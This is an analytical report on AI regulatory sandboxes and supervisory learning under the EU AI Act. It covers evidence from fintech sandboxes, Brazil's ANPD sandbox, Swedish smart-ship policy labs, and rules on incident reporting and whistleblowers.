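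UNESCO's Report on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities recommends a stage-gate model for deciding when a company may move on. The model divides a project into stages, and a system must pass a decision point, or gate, to advance from one stage to the next. At gates 0 and 1, the authority checks whether the company is eligible and which risk category its system belongs to. Gates 2 to 6 cover detailed technical and ethical evaluation.

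The authority would also consider business readiness, which includes a company's customers, expertise, funding and market potential. The stated reason is that a technically mature product can still fail commercially. But these criteria favour firms that investors already like, and do little to identify those an authority could learn from. Officials might learn more from a poorly funded company with an unusual legal problem than from a successful one with a familiar product.

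The paper matches the sandbox services to existing EU organisations and finds a partner for all but one: help with other EU and national laws and with involving data protection authorities and other regulators. It concludes that the authorities in charge of sandboxes must develop this capacity themselves.

The gap is serious because Article 57 makes this service compulsory. Data protection authorities must take part whenever a system in the sandbox processes personal data, as most high-risk systems in recruitment or credit do. If they don't take part, the company also loses its protection against data protection fines, which can be heavy.

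A second weakness, according to Seferi, Rotolo and Billi, is that many tools for checking compliance do not fit the AI Act well, so authorities in different countries could interpret the Act differently. Researchers have begun to work on this problem. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025), for example, proposes a framework for technical assessment inside sandboxes.

### One start-up's route through the pipeline

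Suppose a start-up has an idea for software that ranks job applicants. It goes to a Digital Innovation Hub at level 2, before it has a working prototype. The hub explains that recruitment is a high-risk use, offers training and helps the founders look for funding. Some months later, the company has a prototype that can rank old applications, and it applies to the national sandbox at level 4.

The authority confirms at the first gates that the system is eligible and high-risk. It also sees an unsettled legal question, because the software gives lower scores to people with career gaps, which could disadvantage women who have taken parental leave.

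The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. For six months, two employers will run the software alongside their usual procedure, but recruiters will not see its rankings, so a bad score cannot keep anyone from being hired. The data protection authority joins because applications contain personal data.

An AI Factory supplies computing power during the tests. Finding a place to test is harder, because the four Testing and Experimentation Facilities specialise in food and farming, health care, manufacturing, and smart cities, and none covers recruitment. The company and the authority therefore have to design the test themselves, which takes up officials' time but probably teaches them more than watching someone else's test would.

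The results show that the software does rank women returning from parental leave lower than similar applicants. The company removes career gaps from the model and repeats the test. If the company had found no effective remedy, the authority could have ended its participation in the sandbox. Instead, the authority writes an exit report, which the company uses as evidence when it assesses its own product before sale.

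Officials now know that career gaps can lead to indirect discrimination, and they can look for the same fault in other recruitment software. Sharing this knowledge more widely is harder, because the Commission and the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, may read the exit report only if the company agrees. The report can be published only if both the company and the authority consent. But the authority must describe the sandbox's lessons and incidents in an annual report and put at least a summary of that report online.

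A year later, employers may be using the software for different jobs and a different pool of applicants. The pipeline's seventh step is called reporting and monitoring, but the paper does not specify what data the authority would receive about a product on the market. Under the Act, the start-up would have to notice such changes through its post-market monitoring.

### Porciuncula's measures for public trust

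Lorrayne Porciuncula's paper in the UNESCO volume is about the public's view of sandboxes. Porciuncula works for the Datasphere Initiative, which studies how to govern data and had mapped 66 sandboxes worldwide by January 2025. The count covers sandboxes for "data, AI, or technology", though it is sometimes taken to mean only AI sandboxes, and the paper can be read that way too. Most are national programmes in richer countries. Their aims vary. Norway's tests whether AI products comply with data protection law, while one in Singapore evaluates whether generative AI is trustworthy.

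Porciuncula argues that AI sandboxes face more suspicion than financial ones. People already worry about bias, privacy and jobs, and many regulators lack technical expertise. A sandbox run in private can also look like cover for a harmful product. The Datasphere Initiative divides a sandbox into five phases, and the paper recommends ways to earn trust in each.

| Phase | Main measure | Example of what the authority would do |
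|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Define the problem openly | Explain why ordinary regulation is not enough, and how to tell whether the sandbox has succeeded |
| Planning | Involve outsiders early | Give civil society groups a say in the design |
| Execution | Test rigorously | State hypotheses, set rules for handling data and prepare responses to likely failures |
| Communication and engagement | Report during the tests | Publish interim findings and explain decisions in plain language |
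| Closure and evaluation | Account for the results | Interview participants and report to companies, regulators and the public |

The first measure would be the most useful for finding out whether authorities learn. An authority that writes down its questions and criteria for success before the tests cannot easily switch afterwards to ones that make the results look better. For example, the authority supervising the start-up could ask in advance whether removing career gaps reduces the disadvantage for returning mothers without making the rankings less accurate.

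Porciuncula's recommendations on openness go further than the AI Act. The Act requires public annual reports, or summaries of them, but does not require updates while tests are under way. A company might refuse to join if competitors could follow its failures as they happened, and Porciuncula accepts that authorities must protect legitimate commercial interests, but does not specify how much they should disclose.

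The paper concludes that a sandbox's value lies in creating lasting trust, rather than in how many companies it supports or how quickly it works. Trust is a poor test for a supervisor to use, because a well-presented sandbox could gain the public's trust even if officials misunderstood the systems in it, and an honest report on a failed experiment could reduce trust even if officials learned a great deal from it. Porciuncula also writes that hands-on work can make up for regulators' lack of expertise. This is plausible, but the paper includes no measurements of officials' knowledge before and after such work.

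### What financial sandboxes did for companies

The best outcome studies come from finance, where sandboxes have existed longest. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examined the sandbox of the FCA, the British financial regulator. It found that fintechs, companies that offer financial services through new technology, raised 15% more capital after they entered. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, and they were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

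Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, the researchers could compare those that had already entered with those that would enter later, as VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains. Simply comparing firms inside the sandbox with firms outside would exaggerate the benefit, because the FCA probably admits stronger firms. Later entrants passed the same selection, so they should be more like the firms already inside. The data in Cornelli and colleagues' *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, the first version of the study, run from the start of 2014 to mid-2019.

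This design does not remove every source of error. For example, a firm might apply just when it is about to seek investment, and would then have raised money anyway. Even so, the study is much more reliable than the figures often cited in arguments for AI sandboxes. The Future of Life Institute reports that firms which successfully completed testing with the FCA received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That figure excludes firms whose tests failed, and it does not separate the sandbox's effect from the quality of the firms. The same doubts apply to the institute's claim that the FCA sandbox cut the average authorisation time by 40%.

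Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found positive effects on the British fintech industry beyond the sandbox's participants. By contrast, Ojeda Plasencia (2023), a master's thesis on European countries between 2013 and 2021, found no significant relationship between having a sandbox and the outside equity funding that fintechs received. The two British results and this one could all be right. Britain's sandbox may be unusually good, or investors may move money to participants from other firms, which would raise funding inside a sandbox without changing a country's total. The thesis is also weaker evidence, because comparing a limited number of countries can easily miss a modest effect.

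None of these results shows what happened inside the regulator. A fintech can raise more money because officials improved its product or because investors take its admission to the sandbox as a sign of official approval. Hellmann and colleagues quote interviews by the consultancy Deloitte in which firms said acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers, although the FCA insists it does not pick winners. If this added credibility explains much of the effect, firms could have benefited even where officials learned nothing.

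### What authorities have learned from AI sandboxes

Spain provides the most concrete evidence so far that authorities learn from sandboxes. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems. In December of that year the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines to help companies comply with the AI Act, and Marcelin credits experience from the sandbox for them. Officials worked with real products and turned what they learned into advice any company can use, well before the high-risk duties take effect.

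The agency produced useful guidelines, but it is unclear how much of their content came from the sandbox. AESIA might have written much the same advice after reading the Act and consulting experts. A convincing test would compare what officials could do before and after the sandbox, or compare them with officials at an authority without one. For example, both groups could examine the same recruitment software to see how many planted faults each group found.

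There are few other European sandboxes to study. Marcelin cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working AI sandbox. Five member states were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) still counted only one in operation in May 2026, when the EU's legislators agreed to give member states another year.

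The number of countries with a sandbox depends partly on what counts as one. The Future of Life Institute described Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* notes that France and Sweden have run sandboxes for data protection, while other countries have never taken part in a sandbox. Germany has piloted a simulated sandbox, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by its network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. According to EUSAiR's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, the project ran pilots from October 2025 to April 2026 in which companies and regulators tested real cases against the AI Act. Such exercises could prepare officials for a sandbox under Article 57, but they do not show that a country has one.

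There appears to be no newer count. Member states told the AI Board about their sandboxes on 18 November 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) gives neither a number nor any results. More states have probably opened sandboxes since May, or soon will, because the deadline is less than nine months away.

The slow start is useful for research because member states will open their sandboxes at different times, much as British fintechs entered the FCA's sandbox at different times. Researchers could therefore compare experienced authorities with those about to start. They might measure how long each authority takes to answer a company's question, how often it spots a breach, or how often courts overturn its decisions. They would have to start collecting these figures before most of the sandboxes open.

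Sandboxes are also only one way for authorities to learn. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the AI Act, lists several others, including post-market monitoring, reports of serious incidents, market surveillance and assessments of effects on fundamental rights. Most of these concern products in use, so they can reveal drift and user mistakes that a sandbox would miss. A sandbox gives officials more detail and lets them ask for another test, but it covers only a handful of systems whose developers have volunteered, and companies that want to hide problems are unlikely to apply.

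### Favouritism, capture and disguised leniency

Critics worry that a sandbox gives some companies an unfair advantage. *The Sandbox Paradox*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in the United States, warns that customers and investors may no longer be able to tell which products are reliable and which the government is propping up. Regulators could also show favouritism or exchange favours with companies. The interviews with fintechs give some support to the worry about unfair advantage, since admission by itself made firms more credible. Rejected competitors would suffer even if their products were just as good.

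The Mercatus Center would keep sandboxes but recommends entry rules that admit as many qualified firms as possible. It would also let outside bodies, such as industry groups, manage entry for their members. Admitting more firms would reduce favouritism, but an authority with few staff could not supervise many firms closely. Letting industry groups manage entry could move the favouritism to those groups, where established members might keep out newcomers. Publishing the selection criteria and the reasons for each rejection would be simpler, and would fit Porciuncula's advice on openness. EUSAiR's business criteria would make favouritism worse, because an official's view of a company's market potential is hard to check.

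A related danger is regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the industry it supervises. Months of cooperation can make officials sympathetic to a company, and they may later have to judge a product they helped shape. If the start-up's software turned out to discriminate after all, an official who took action against it would be admitting that the sandbox had missed the problem. The Act's requirement to look favourably on exit reports adds to the pressure not to act.

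The Act provides some protection against capture, since data protection authorities and other regulators take part and the authority must report every year. It does not require different officials to handle a company after it leaves the sandbox. An authority could adopt such a rule itself, but it would lose some of the knowledge its staff had gained. An authority with only two or three AI specialists may have to use the same people.

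The criticism that sandboxes are disguised leniency applies less to AI sandboxes in the EU than to those elsewhere. Texas, for instance, has approved a sandbox that will exempt participants from some rules, according to *Global AI sandboxes overview*. Under the AI Act, participants must still meet every requirement before they sell their product, they must pay for any damage, and the authority can stop the tests. They do get relief from fines, because a company that feared punishment would hide its problems from the officials who are supposed to learn about them.

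Authorities can still use their discretion leniently. Article 57 requires them to use it "with the objective of supporting innovation". One authority might accept a small disadvantage for returning mothers while another demands further changes. Marcelin warns that companies could choose the least strict sandbox, and that countries with fewer resources may supervise less well. Common rules under Article 58 could address these problems, but they would have to cover how strictly authorities test, as well as how companies apply and leave.

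*Testbed Europe* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, objects to the whole approach. It argues that the AI Act has become a space for perpetual experimentation, which makes it less stable as a law. Companies do need to know what the rules are, but sandboxes are a weak example of the problem. Spain's sandbox produced guidelines that should make the law clearer, and legislators themselves caused the largest disruption so far by postponing the high-risk duties.

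The UNESCO volume contains some of the sharpest criticism of sandboxes. Drawing on experience in Brazil, Lucas Costa Dos Anjos writes that governments have promoted them as a "panacea". A sandbox can then replace deeper reform, and an authority that mainly helps companies with their projects may lose the independent expertise it needs to supervise them. Dos Anjos still favours sandboxes, provided that authorities use them to change how they work. Marcelin cites a similar warning from the World Bank, which found benefits in fintech sandboxes but cautioned that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh them. An official who spends six months on one volunteer's product also has less time to inspect the products of companies that did not take part.

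Supporters of sandboxes reply that without them, regulators often have to learn from failures. The Mercatus Center writes in another paper that sandboxes help regulators see where markets are going, so that they do not have to "play catch-up when something breaks down". This is a reasonable case for a small sandbox that deals with new kinds of product, but a weaker one for a large sandbox that takes staff away from inspections.

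The EU is trying to make sandboxes in all sectors more alike. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. Member states agreed on a non-binding recommendation on 4 December (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). It calls for clear entry conditions and procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm. It also allows sandboxes in general to offer temporary exemptions from the law, which may strengthen the mistaken belief that AI sandboxes do so. Finally, it encourages governments and the Commission to write joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. If that guidance covers only the number of companies admitted and the money they raise,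 it will repeat the main weakness of research on sandboxes in finance.

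## Experiments by authorities in Brazil and Sweden

Two chapters of the UNESCO volume describe experiments in which public bodies took part. Lucas Costa Dos Anjos writes about sandboxes at Brazil's central bank and its data protection authority. Håkan Burden and Susanne Stenberg write about two Swedish projects on smart ships, which use AI for tasks such as docking. Both chapters cover what happened inside the authorities, a subject that research on financial sandboxes mostly leaves out.

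### Brazil's central bank

Brazil's central bank followed the British example and opened a sandbox while the country's fintech sector was growing quickly. The bank authorised seven of the 52 proposals submitted in the first cycle, or 13%. Dos Anjos suggests that this low number may reflect a gap between what the policy promised and what the bank could manage.

The figure alone does not show whether the bank's staff were keen on experiments, because even keen staff would have turned down weak or ineligible proposals. Dos Anjos does not break down the 45 rejections by reason, and the chapter does not follow the seven authorised projects to their end.

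The bank's internal papers are better evidence. Dos Anjos cites 2021 minutes of the committee that ran the sandbox, and reports that the bank's lawyers repeatedly raised the limits of the bank's powers and discretion. According to the chapter, such discussions focus on market distortions, harm to consumers and risks to the financial system, and give much less attention to the possible benefits. The lawyers' caution suggests that a sandbox can take up a lot of officials' time before any company tests anything. It does not prove that they were biased against experiments, since lawyers are supposed to check whether a public body is acting within its powers.

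### Why officials resist experiments

Dos Anjos argues that resistance is a rational response to the incentives officials face. They may be personally liable for a decision that turns out badly, and a failure usually harms a career more than a success helps it. Suppose a proposed test has a 90% chance of producing something useful and a 10% chance of exposing customers' data. The public might gain from going ahead, but refusing is safer for the official who has to approve the test, because they would take much of the blame for a leak and get little credit for a good result.

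Civil servants also learn in their professional training to value legal certainty and established procedures, and many believe that those procedures protect the public better than an experiment would. They may be right, since the procedures are often based on decades of experience. A sandbox also requires lawyers, technical staff and inspectors from different departments to work on the same case, which their organisation may not be set up for. Dos Anjos considers most of these concerns legitimate but concedes that some stubbornness is usually involved too.

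The chapter's answer is "institutional experimentalism". An authority that follows this approach uses experiments to change its own skills, procedures and culture for good, instead of treating a sandbox as a temporary exception for a few companies. Dos Anjos proposes a remedy for each source of resistance:

| Why officials hold back | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| They could be personally liable | Legal protection for decisions made in good faith |
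| They doubt that the law allows experiments | Explicit powers, with defined limits on discretion |
| Failure costs them more than success brings | Promotion criteria and performance measures that give credit for learning |
| They trust established procedures | Training, and a clear account of how experiments serve the authority's mission |
| The work crosses departments | A dedicated unit with its own resources and the power to coordinate |

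Authorities would also decide in advance what would make them intervene in a test or end it. An official who stopped a project could then point to a rule instead of having to defend a personal judgement.

Protection from liability addresses the problem most directly, but if it covered careless decisions as well as honest mistakes, people harmed by an experiment would lose a way of holding officials to account. Performance measures that give credit for learning require an authority to recognise it, which is difficult because almost any failed project can produce a report on lessons learned. Dos Anjos gives good reasons to expect resistance, but does not compare agencies that have adopted these remedies with agencies that have not, so the chapter does not show which remedy an authority should try first.

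### The data protection authority's AI sandbox

Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) began planning an AI sandbox before the country had a law on AI. Brazil still had no such law in August 2026, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The sandbox's legal basis is instead a complementary law from 2021, according to the OECD's entry on it, *Regulatory Sandbox* (2026).

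ANPD opened a public consultation in October 2023 and received 71 responses. According to LegisMap's *Ação foi mencionada em relatório sobre governança de inteligência artificial*, 35 of them, almost half, came from companies or business groups, 15 from individual citizens, 10 from civil society, six from academics and five from public bodies. All but five of the responses came from within Brazil.

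In January 2024, long before there were any results, ANPD (2024) announced that the World Economic Forum had mentioned the project in a report on AI governance. ANPD was still reading the consultation responses at the time. LegisMap reports that Thiago Moraes, ANPD's coordinator for innovation and research, took the mention as a sign that the authority had chosen the right technical parameters.

ANPD showed the same legal caution that Dos Anjos describes at the central bank. The attorney general's office reviewed the draft call for participants (AGU, 2024), and one of ANPD's directors approved it with changes (Wimmer, 2024, *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*). ANPD issued the call on 27 June 2025 and published the selection on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*. Dos Anjos mentions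 a projected timeline of 18 to 24 months from proposal to final report, but ANPD took two years from the consultation just to choose the companies.

The call admitted up to three participants for twenty months. ANPD required applicants to develop techniques that promote algorithmic transparency, meaning that people can find out how a system reaches its results. Before the tests, the companies went through a "levelling phase" of training in how the regulator works. Dos Anjos sees the small number of places as deliberate, because an authority can supervise three companies closely but not thirty.

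Six companies passed the selection. ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/2025* ranks Metatext first with 17.24 points, Synapse second with 16.33 and IA Greenworld third with 14.10. Prevvine missed third place by 0.1 points but later joined the sandbox, and IA Greenworld is no longer participating.

### How the tests work

A centre for AI at the University of São Paulo designed the test method and carries out the technical work, and ANPD's sandbox commission approved the method. ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* sets out six cycles of tests. The first is for preparation, and each of the others has three phases:

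1. The company describes its system, including the data it uses, how mature the technology is, which other regulators are involved and what it tells users.
2. The university team tests the system, and ranks the risks by probability and impact.
3. The team writes an opinion for each company, which guides the next cycle.

The team compares each system with its own starting point, so it can see whether a company has corrected a fault, but not whether the company would have corrected it without the sandbox.

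ANPD also plans to record its own learning. Its indicators include the number and quality of gaps the tests reveal in the rules, the usefulness of the evidence for later supervision, and whether the lessons apply to other AI systems. Few of the sandboxes discussed so far have tried to measure this. The indicators are rather weak, though, because ANPD will judge the usefulness of its own evidence, and a long list of gaps could result from either careful officials or badly written rules.

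The first cycle began on 18 March 2026 and was spent on setup. ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* shows that much of this work was mundane. Connecting Prevvine's medical chatbot to the university's evaluation software took three rounds of adjustments. Synapse needed a secure connection, a dedicated computer and agreed hours for sending data. The companies were e-mailing documents to the coordinator's university address when they should have been using a shared platform.

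| Company | Product | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metatext | Security software for AI agents and generative AI | Narrower tests, on transparency and the anonymisation of bank customers' data | Meeting on results held on 31 July 2026 |
| Synapse | Management of passenger flows in rail transport | Secure link to the university | 45 points out of 100; stays in the sandbox on conditions |
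| Prevvine | Medical chatbot | Link to evaluation software; 89 points by its own assessment | 60 points after outside review |

To test the chatbot, the team recruited five doctors from different parts of Brazil, each of whom would write 30 prompts and judge the answers, for a total of 150 answers. Even if none contained a dangerous error, the true error rate could be as high as about 2%, since a system with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing 150 independent tests (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048). A 2% rate would mean many errors in software that advised thousands of patients. The doctors' prompts are also not a random sample of what real users ask, so the test is better at finding faults than at estimating how common they are.

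### What the sandbox has produced so far

Rijo (2026) reports in *Brazil's ANPD keeps Synapse in AI sandbox despite scoring 45 of 100* that, in the second cycle, Prevvine gave itself 89 out of 100 on a framework based on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Specialists lowered the score to 60 after checking its answers against documents, interviews and the sandbox plan. They also found that data Prevvine had called anonymised were only pseudonymised. Pseudonymised data can still be linked back to a person, so Brazil's data protection law continued to apply in full.

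This matters for the EU too, where most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products. However, one company is a small sample. The score also covers governance as well as technology, so a company can lose points for poor documentation, and the fall does not mean that the chatbot gives worse answers than Prevvine thought.

ANPD's treatment of Synapse is harder to defend. The framework requires 50 points to continue, and Synapse stayed in with 45. ANPD had reasons to be lenient, since it may learn more from a company with problems, and expelling one of three participants would have shrunk the experiment by a third. But ANPD did not enforce the minimum the first time a company missed it, so the next company will have little reason to worry about missing it. ANPD could have avoided this by deciding beforehand when it would make exceptions, as Dos Anjos recommends.

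A company could also earn a high total score despite doing badly on an important criterion. Transparency, the main subject of the sandbox, accounts for 15 of the 100 points and technical security for 10, so a company could score zero on security and still reach 90. Separate minimum scores for the most important criteria would prevent this.

Lobato reported in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (September 2026) that the tests were in their final phase and that ANPD expected to publish full results by the end of October. That was probably too optimistic, since the report on the second of six cycles only attracted coverage that month, and the full results do not appear to have come out by early December. ANPD intends to make its consolidated suggestions for regulation after the sixth cycle.

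According to Lobato, the authority's innovation department grew from 17 people in April to 43 in September, and the authority is setting up its own AI centre. A second sandbox, planned for 2027, will deal with the law that protects children online. This fits the idea of institutional experimentalism, but new duties under that law may explain the extra staff just as well as the sandbox does.

It is also unclear how much of the expertise belongs to ANPD. The university that runs the tests has no product to sell, but ANPD's officials could still end up approving tests they could not run themselves. Rijo notes that ANPD's enforcement plan for 2026 and 2027 includes 20 inspections of AI systems. These should provide some evidence. If inspectors use the sandbox's methods and find faults they would otherwise have missed, ANPD will have learned something it can use on companies that did not volunteer.

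### Two Swedish policy labs on smart ships

Burden and Stenberg, who work at the research institute RISE, call their method a policy lab. In a policy lab, companies, public bodies and researchers work out together how existing laws, standards and guidelines apply to a new product, and who has the power to decide what. They go back and forth between the problem and possible solutions, as designers do. RISE both led the discussions in the two labs and studied them.

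The first lab ran from March 2021 to June 2022. Its six partners included the Swedish Transport Agency, which supervises shipping, as well as two technology companies and a public ferry operator. They met every month, online because of the pandemic, and discussed three cases. One of these, the remote piloting of ships, did not involve AI. The others were crewed road ferries with AI-assisted docking and cruise control, and small boats without a crew.

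The group found that normal certification would not be enough for the new ferries, because it checks a ship against technical requirements that were not written for such systems. Burden and Stenberg recommend adding a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When the participants tried out the Transport Agency's guidelines for trials on mock-ups, they also found a gap in the national rules on market surveillance. The rules do not cover boats under five metres that carry no passengers, so nobody would certify a small autonomous boat, although its operator would still have to avoid collisions and pollution.

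The agency published those guidelines while the lab was running. Their file number dates from 2020, so the agency had apparently started work on them before the lab began, and they were not solely a result of the lab.

The second lab ran from February 2023 to February 2025 and moved on to testing a real ship on the water, the passenger ferry MF Estelle in central Stockholm. The partners were the ferry's operator Torghatten, the start-up Zeabuz, Stockholm's port company, the classification society DNV and RISE. The Transport Agency did not take part, mainly because it had no staff available, so the lab had no supervisory authority among its members. RISE partly made up for this by holding meetings and demonstrations for the authorities.

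In the first trial, the team sent navigational instructions from the steering console to the engine room wirelessly and compared this with the usual cable transmission. Some information got lost, but this was not critical because the signals contained redundant information. Burden and Stenberg do not give a figure for the loss. The partners decided on the second trial only after evaluating the first. In the second, they operated the ferry remotely from Trondheim in Norway.

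The lab submitted a safety case to the Transport Agency with its notification of each trial. The documents covered cybersecurity and passenger safety. For the wireless trial, such an argument might have been built like this:

- **Claim:** the ferry stays under control when the engine room receives its instructions by radio.
- **Argument:** a lost message is harmless if the next one repeats the information in time, and the crew can take over if the link fails.
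- **Evidence:** measurements of how often messages get lost, and a test in which someone cuts the link on purpose.

An official can question each of these steps without first writing a technical standard for wireless steering. This makes safety cases attractive for new technology, but the official then depends on the evidence the company chooses to provide. In the second lab, Zeabuz kept the trial data on its own servers.

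The notifications were the first for smart-ship trials in Swedish waters, so the Transport Agency had to work out how to process and answer them, which modestly increased its capacity. The notifications and safety cases are public, so other companies can copy or criticise them. Burden and Stenberg call the result a "first practice", an initial interpretation of the rules that may become best practice if others adopt it.

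The partners began the ferry trials with the idea that the ship's master could work from the shore. By the end, they saw more value in reducing the number of crew on other vessels, or the qualifications crew members need. This matters to a supervisor because a safety case for a fully crewed ferry does not cover one with fewer people on board to deal with a fire.

### What the accounts of insiders can establish

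People closely involved in the experiments wrote both chapters. Burden and Stenberg evaluated labs they had run. Dos Anjos heads ANPD's innovation department and sits on the commission that oversees its AI sandbox, although the chapter carries a notice that it expresses a personal academic view. Dos Anjos writes that the Brazilian evidence suggests the effort is worth it. That evidence cannot include any tests of AI, because the chapter appeared four months before the AI sandbox's first cycle.

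None of the four projects had a comparison group, and they were not a random sample of the experiments that authorities have tried, so they cannot show that officials who take part in a sandbox or policy lab supervise better than those who do not. The Swedish labs also provide little evidence about supervising AI itself. They looked at how maritime rules apply to AI systems but did not examine how those systems were developed, and the wireless trial would have made sense even on a ship without AI.

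The accounts are more convincing where they describe difficulties. Insiders have little reason to invent a staff shortage or timid lawyers, and these problems appeared in two countries with very different administrations. The projects also show that a small authority can have outsiders check a company's self-assessment, and that a supervisor can respond to a safety case for a kind of ship that the rules did not foresee.

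### Whether to invest in equipment first

The two chapters disagree about technical infrastructure. Burden and Stenberg recommend "not investing in technical infrastructure until there is a concrete need". They argue that companies usually have the tools to test their own systems, and that adapting to an authority's tools would take time and money that smaller firms may not have. If officials want to see a test, the developer can run it with its own software and control how much it shares.

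Dos Anjos takes the opposite view, arguing that authorities need infrastructure to monitor AI systems and staff who can analyse the data, and that building this capacity takes "sustained investment and strategic planning rather than ad hoc responses". Zandermann's plan for continuous observation would need even more equipment.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the authors want the equipment for different purposes. The Swedish labs helped willing companies with products that were not yet in general use, which Burden and Stenberg explicitly distinguish from market surveillance. A company under investigation has a reason to choose flattering tests, so an authority would need some way of checking the results itself, rather than only watching the developer's own demonstration.

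They still differ over timing. An authority that waits for a concrete need may find a discriminatory credit model and then spend a year acquiring the means to examine it, while one that buys early may get a system that fits none of the products it supervises. Brazil's experience gives some support to the Swedish advice, because the university team could not settle on a method for testing Metatext until it understood the product, and had to adapt its existing software to Prevvine's product. The review that took 29 points off Prevvine's score relied mainly on specialists with access to documents and company staff. An authority with a small budget would probably do better to invest first in hiring such specialists and securing the legal right to see the documents than in a monitoring platform.

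## Incident reporting and prohibited uses

Through sandboxes and policy labs, an authority sees only the products of companies that volunteer. In the UNESCO volume, Tereza Zoumpalova of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argues that to oversee the rest of the market, authorities need early reports of harm and red lines. Early reports let them contain a failure while it is small. Red lines are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours judged too dangerous to permit.

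Zoumpalova presents both incident reporting and bans on certain uses as good for business, because with clear limits developers know what they may build and investors can avoid funding products that regulators later forbid. For example, companies scraped faces from social media for years before several jurisdictions restricted this. The chapter has no data on investment, and the benefit depends on how clear the limits are in practice.

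### From hazard to crisis

Zoumpalova describes four stages through which an AI failure can grow. One of UNESCO's training cases for officials illustrates them with a fictional deepfake program called Faux-Face.

| Stage | Meaning | Faux-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A danger that has not yet harmed anyone | The program can make convincing fake videos |
| Incident | Contained, local harm | A fake video of a public figure announces a stock market crash, and investors sell in panic |
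| Emergency | A fast-moving threat that overwhelms normal responses | The panic spreads faster than financial safeguards can stop it |
| Crisis | Mass harm across borders | Several economies become unstable |

The earlier an authority steps in, the less it has to do, but some failures may be widespread from the start. Zoumpalova cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2025 that one update to a widely used model can affect millions of people at once. Authorities would have little time to react to such a failure, so Zoumpalova also wants them to prepare crisis plans that set out when to escalate, how agencies will work together and what to tell the public.

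The Faux-Face example shows a gap in the law that the chapter does not mention. The AI Act's main reporting duty covers high-risk systems, and a general deepfake program is not in a high-risk category, so its provider would probably not have to report the panic. Zoumpalova relies instead on Article 50, which requires providers to put a machine-detectable mark on AI-generated video. That could help a platform find the fake, but a person who wants to crash the market will try to remove the mark and will not add a visible label.

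### What providers must report

As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

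| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The time limits run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. They are maximums, since a provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably caused the harm. Zoumpalova gives the two-day and ten-day limits but leaves out the general 15-day limit, which would apply to a discriminatory credit model or recruitment tool.

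A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authority. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

Drift alone does not count as a serious incident. When the hypothetical lender's approval rate for one group fell from 54% to 43%, the provider of its model would have to report the fall only if it breached equality law, and the provider would make the first judgement on that. A provider with poor monitoring might never notice the gap, and then the 15 days would not start.

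National authorities will also miss some incidents because the reports go elsewhere. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported through the separate system for medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises must report to the Office instead, which must then forward the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based. If a high-risk system from a company represented in Ireland caused serious harm in Poland, the Irish authority would receive the report, and the Polish one might have to ask for it.

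Providers are unlikely to file reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on what to report. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form for consultation that September, but it does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### Whistleblowers and complaints

Zoumpalova wants authorities to hear from people other than providers, and about hazards as well as harm. Employees are often the first to know that a company has rushed a release or exaggerated what its product can do. In another UNESCO training case, a medical system called MedAIPro misdiagnoses some conditions, and former engineers anonymously reveal that the company cut validation tests short to meet a deadline.

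Neither a conformity assessment nor live monitoring would easily uncover that. An assessor sees the test results the company submits, and operating data show that diagnoses are wrong without showing why. The authority would still have to confirm the engineers' account from validation records. Anonymity may also offer the engineers little protection if only five people worked on the tests.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, although Zoumpalova calls its enforcement patchy. The chapter recommends that authorities build protected channels into their reporting systems. It also cites a proposal for a dedicated AI channel from the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office opened such a channel in November 2025, the month the volume appeared.

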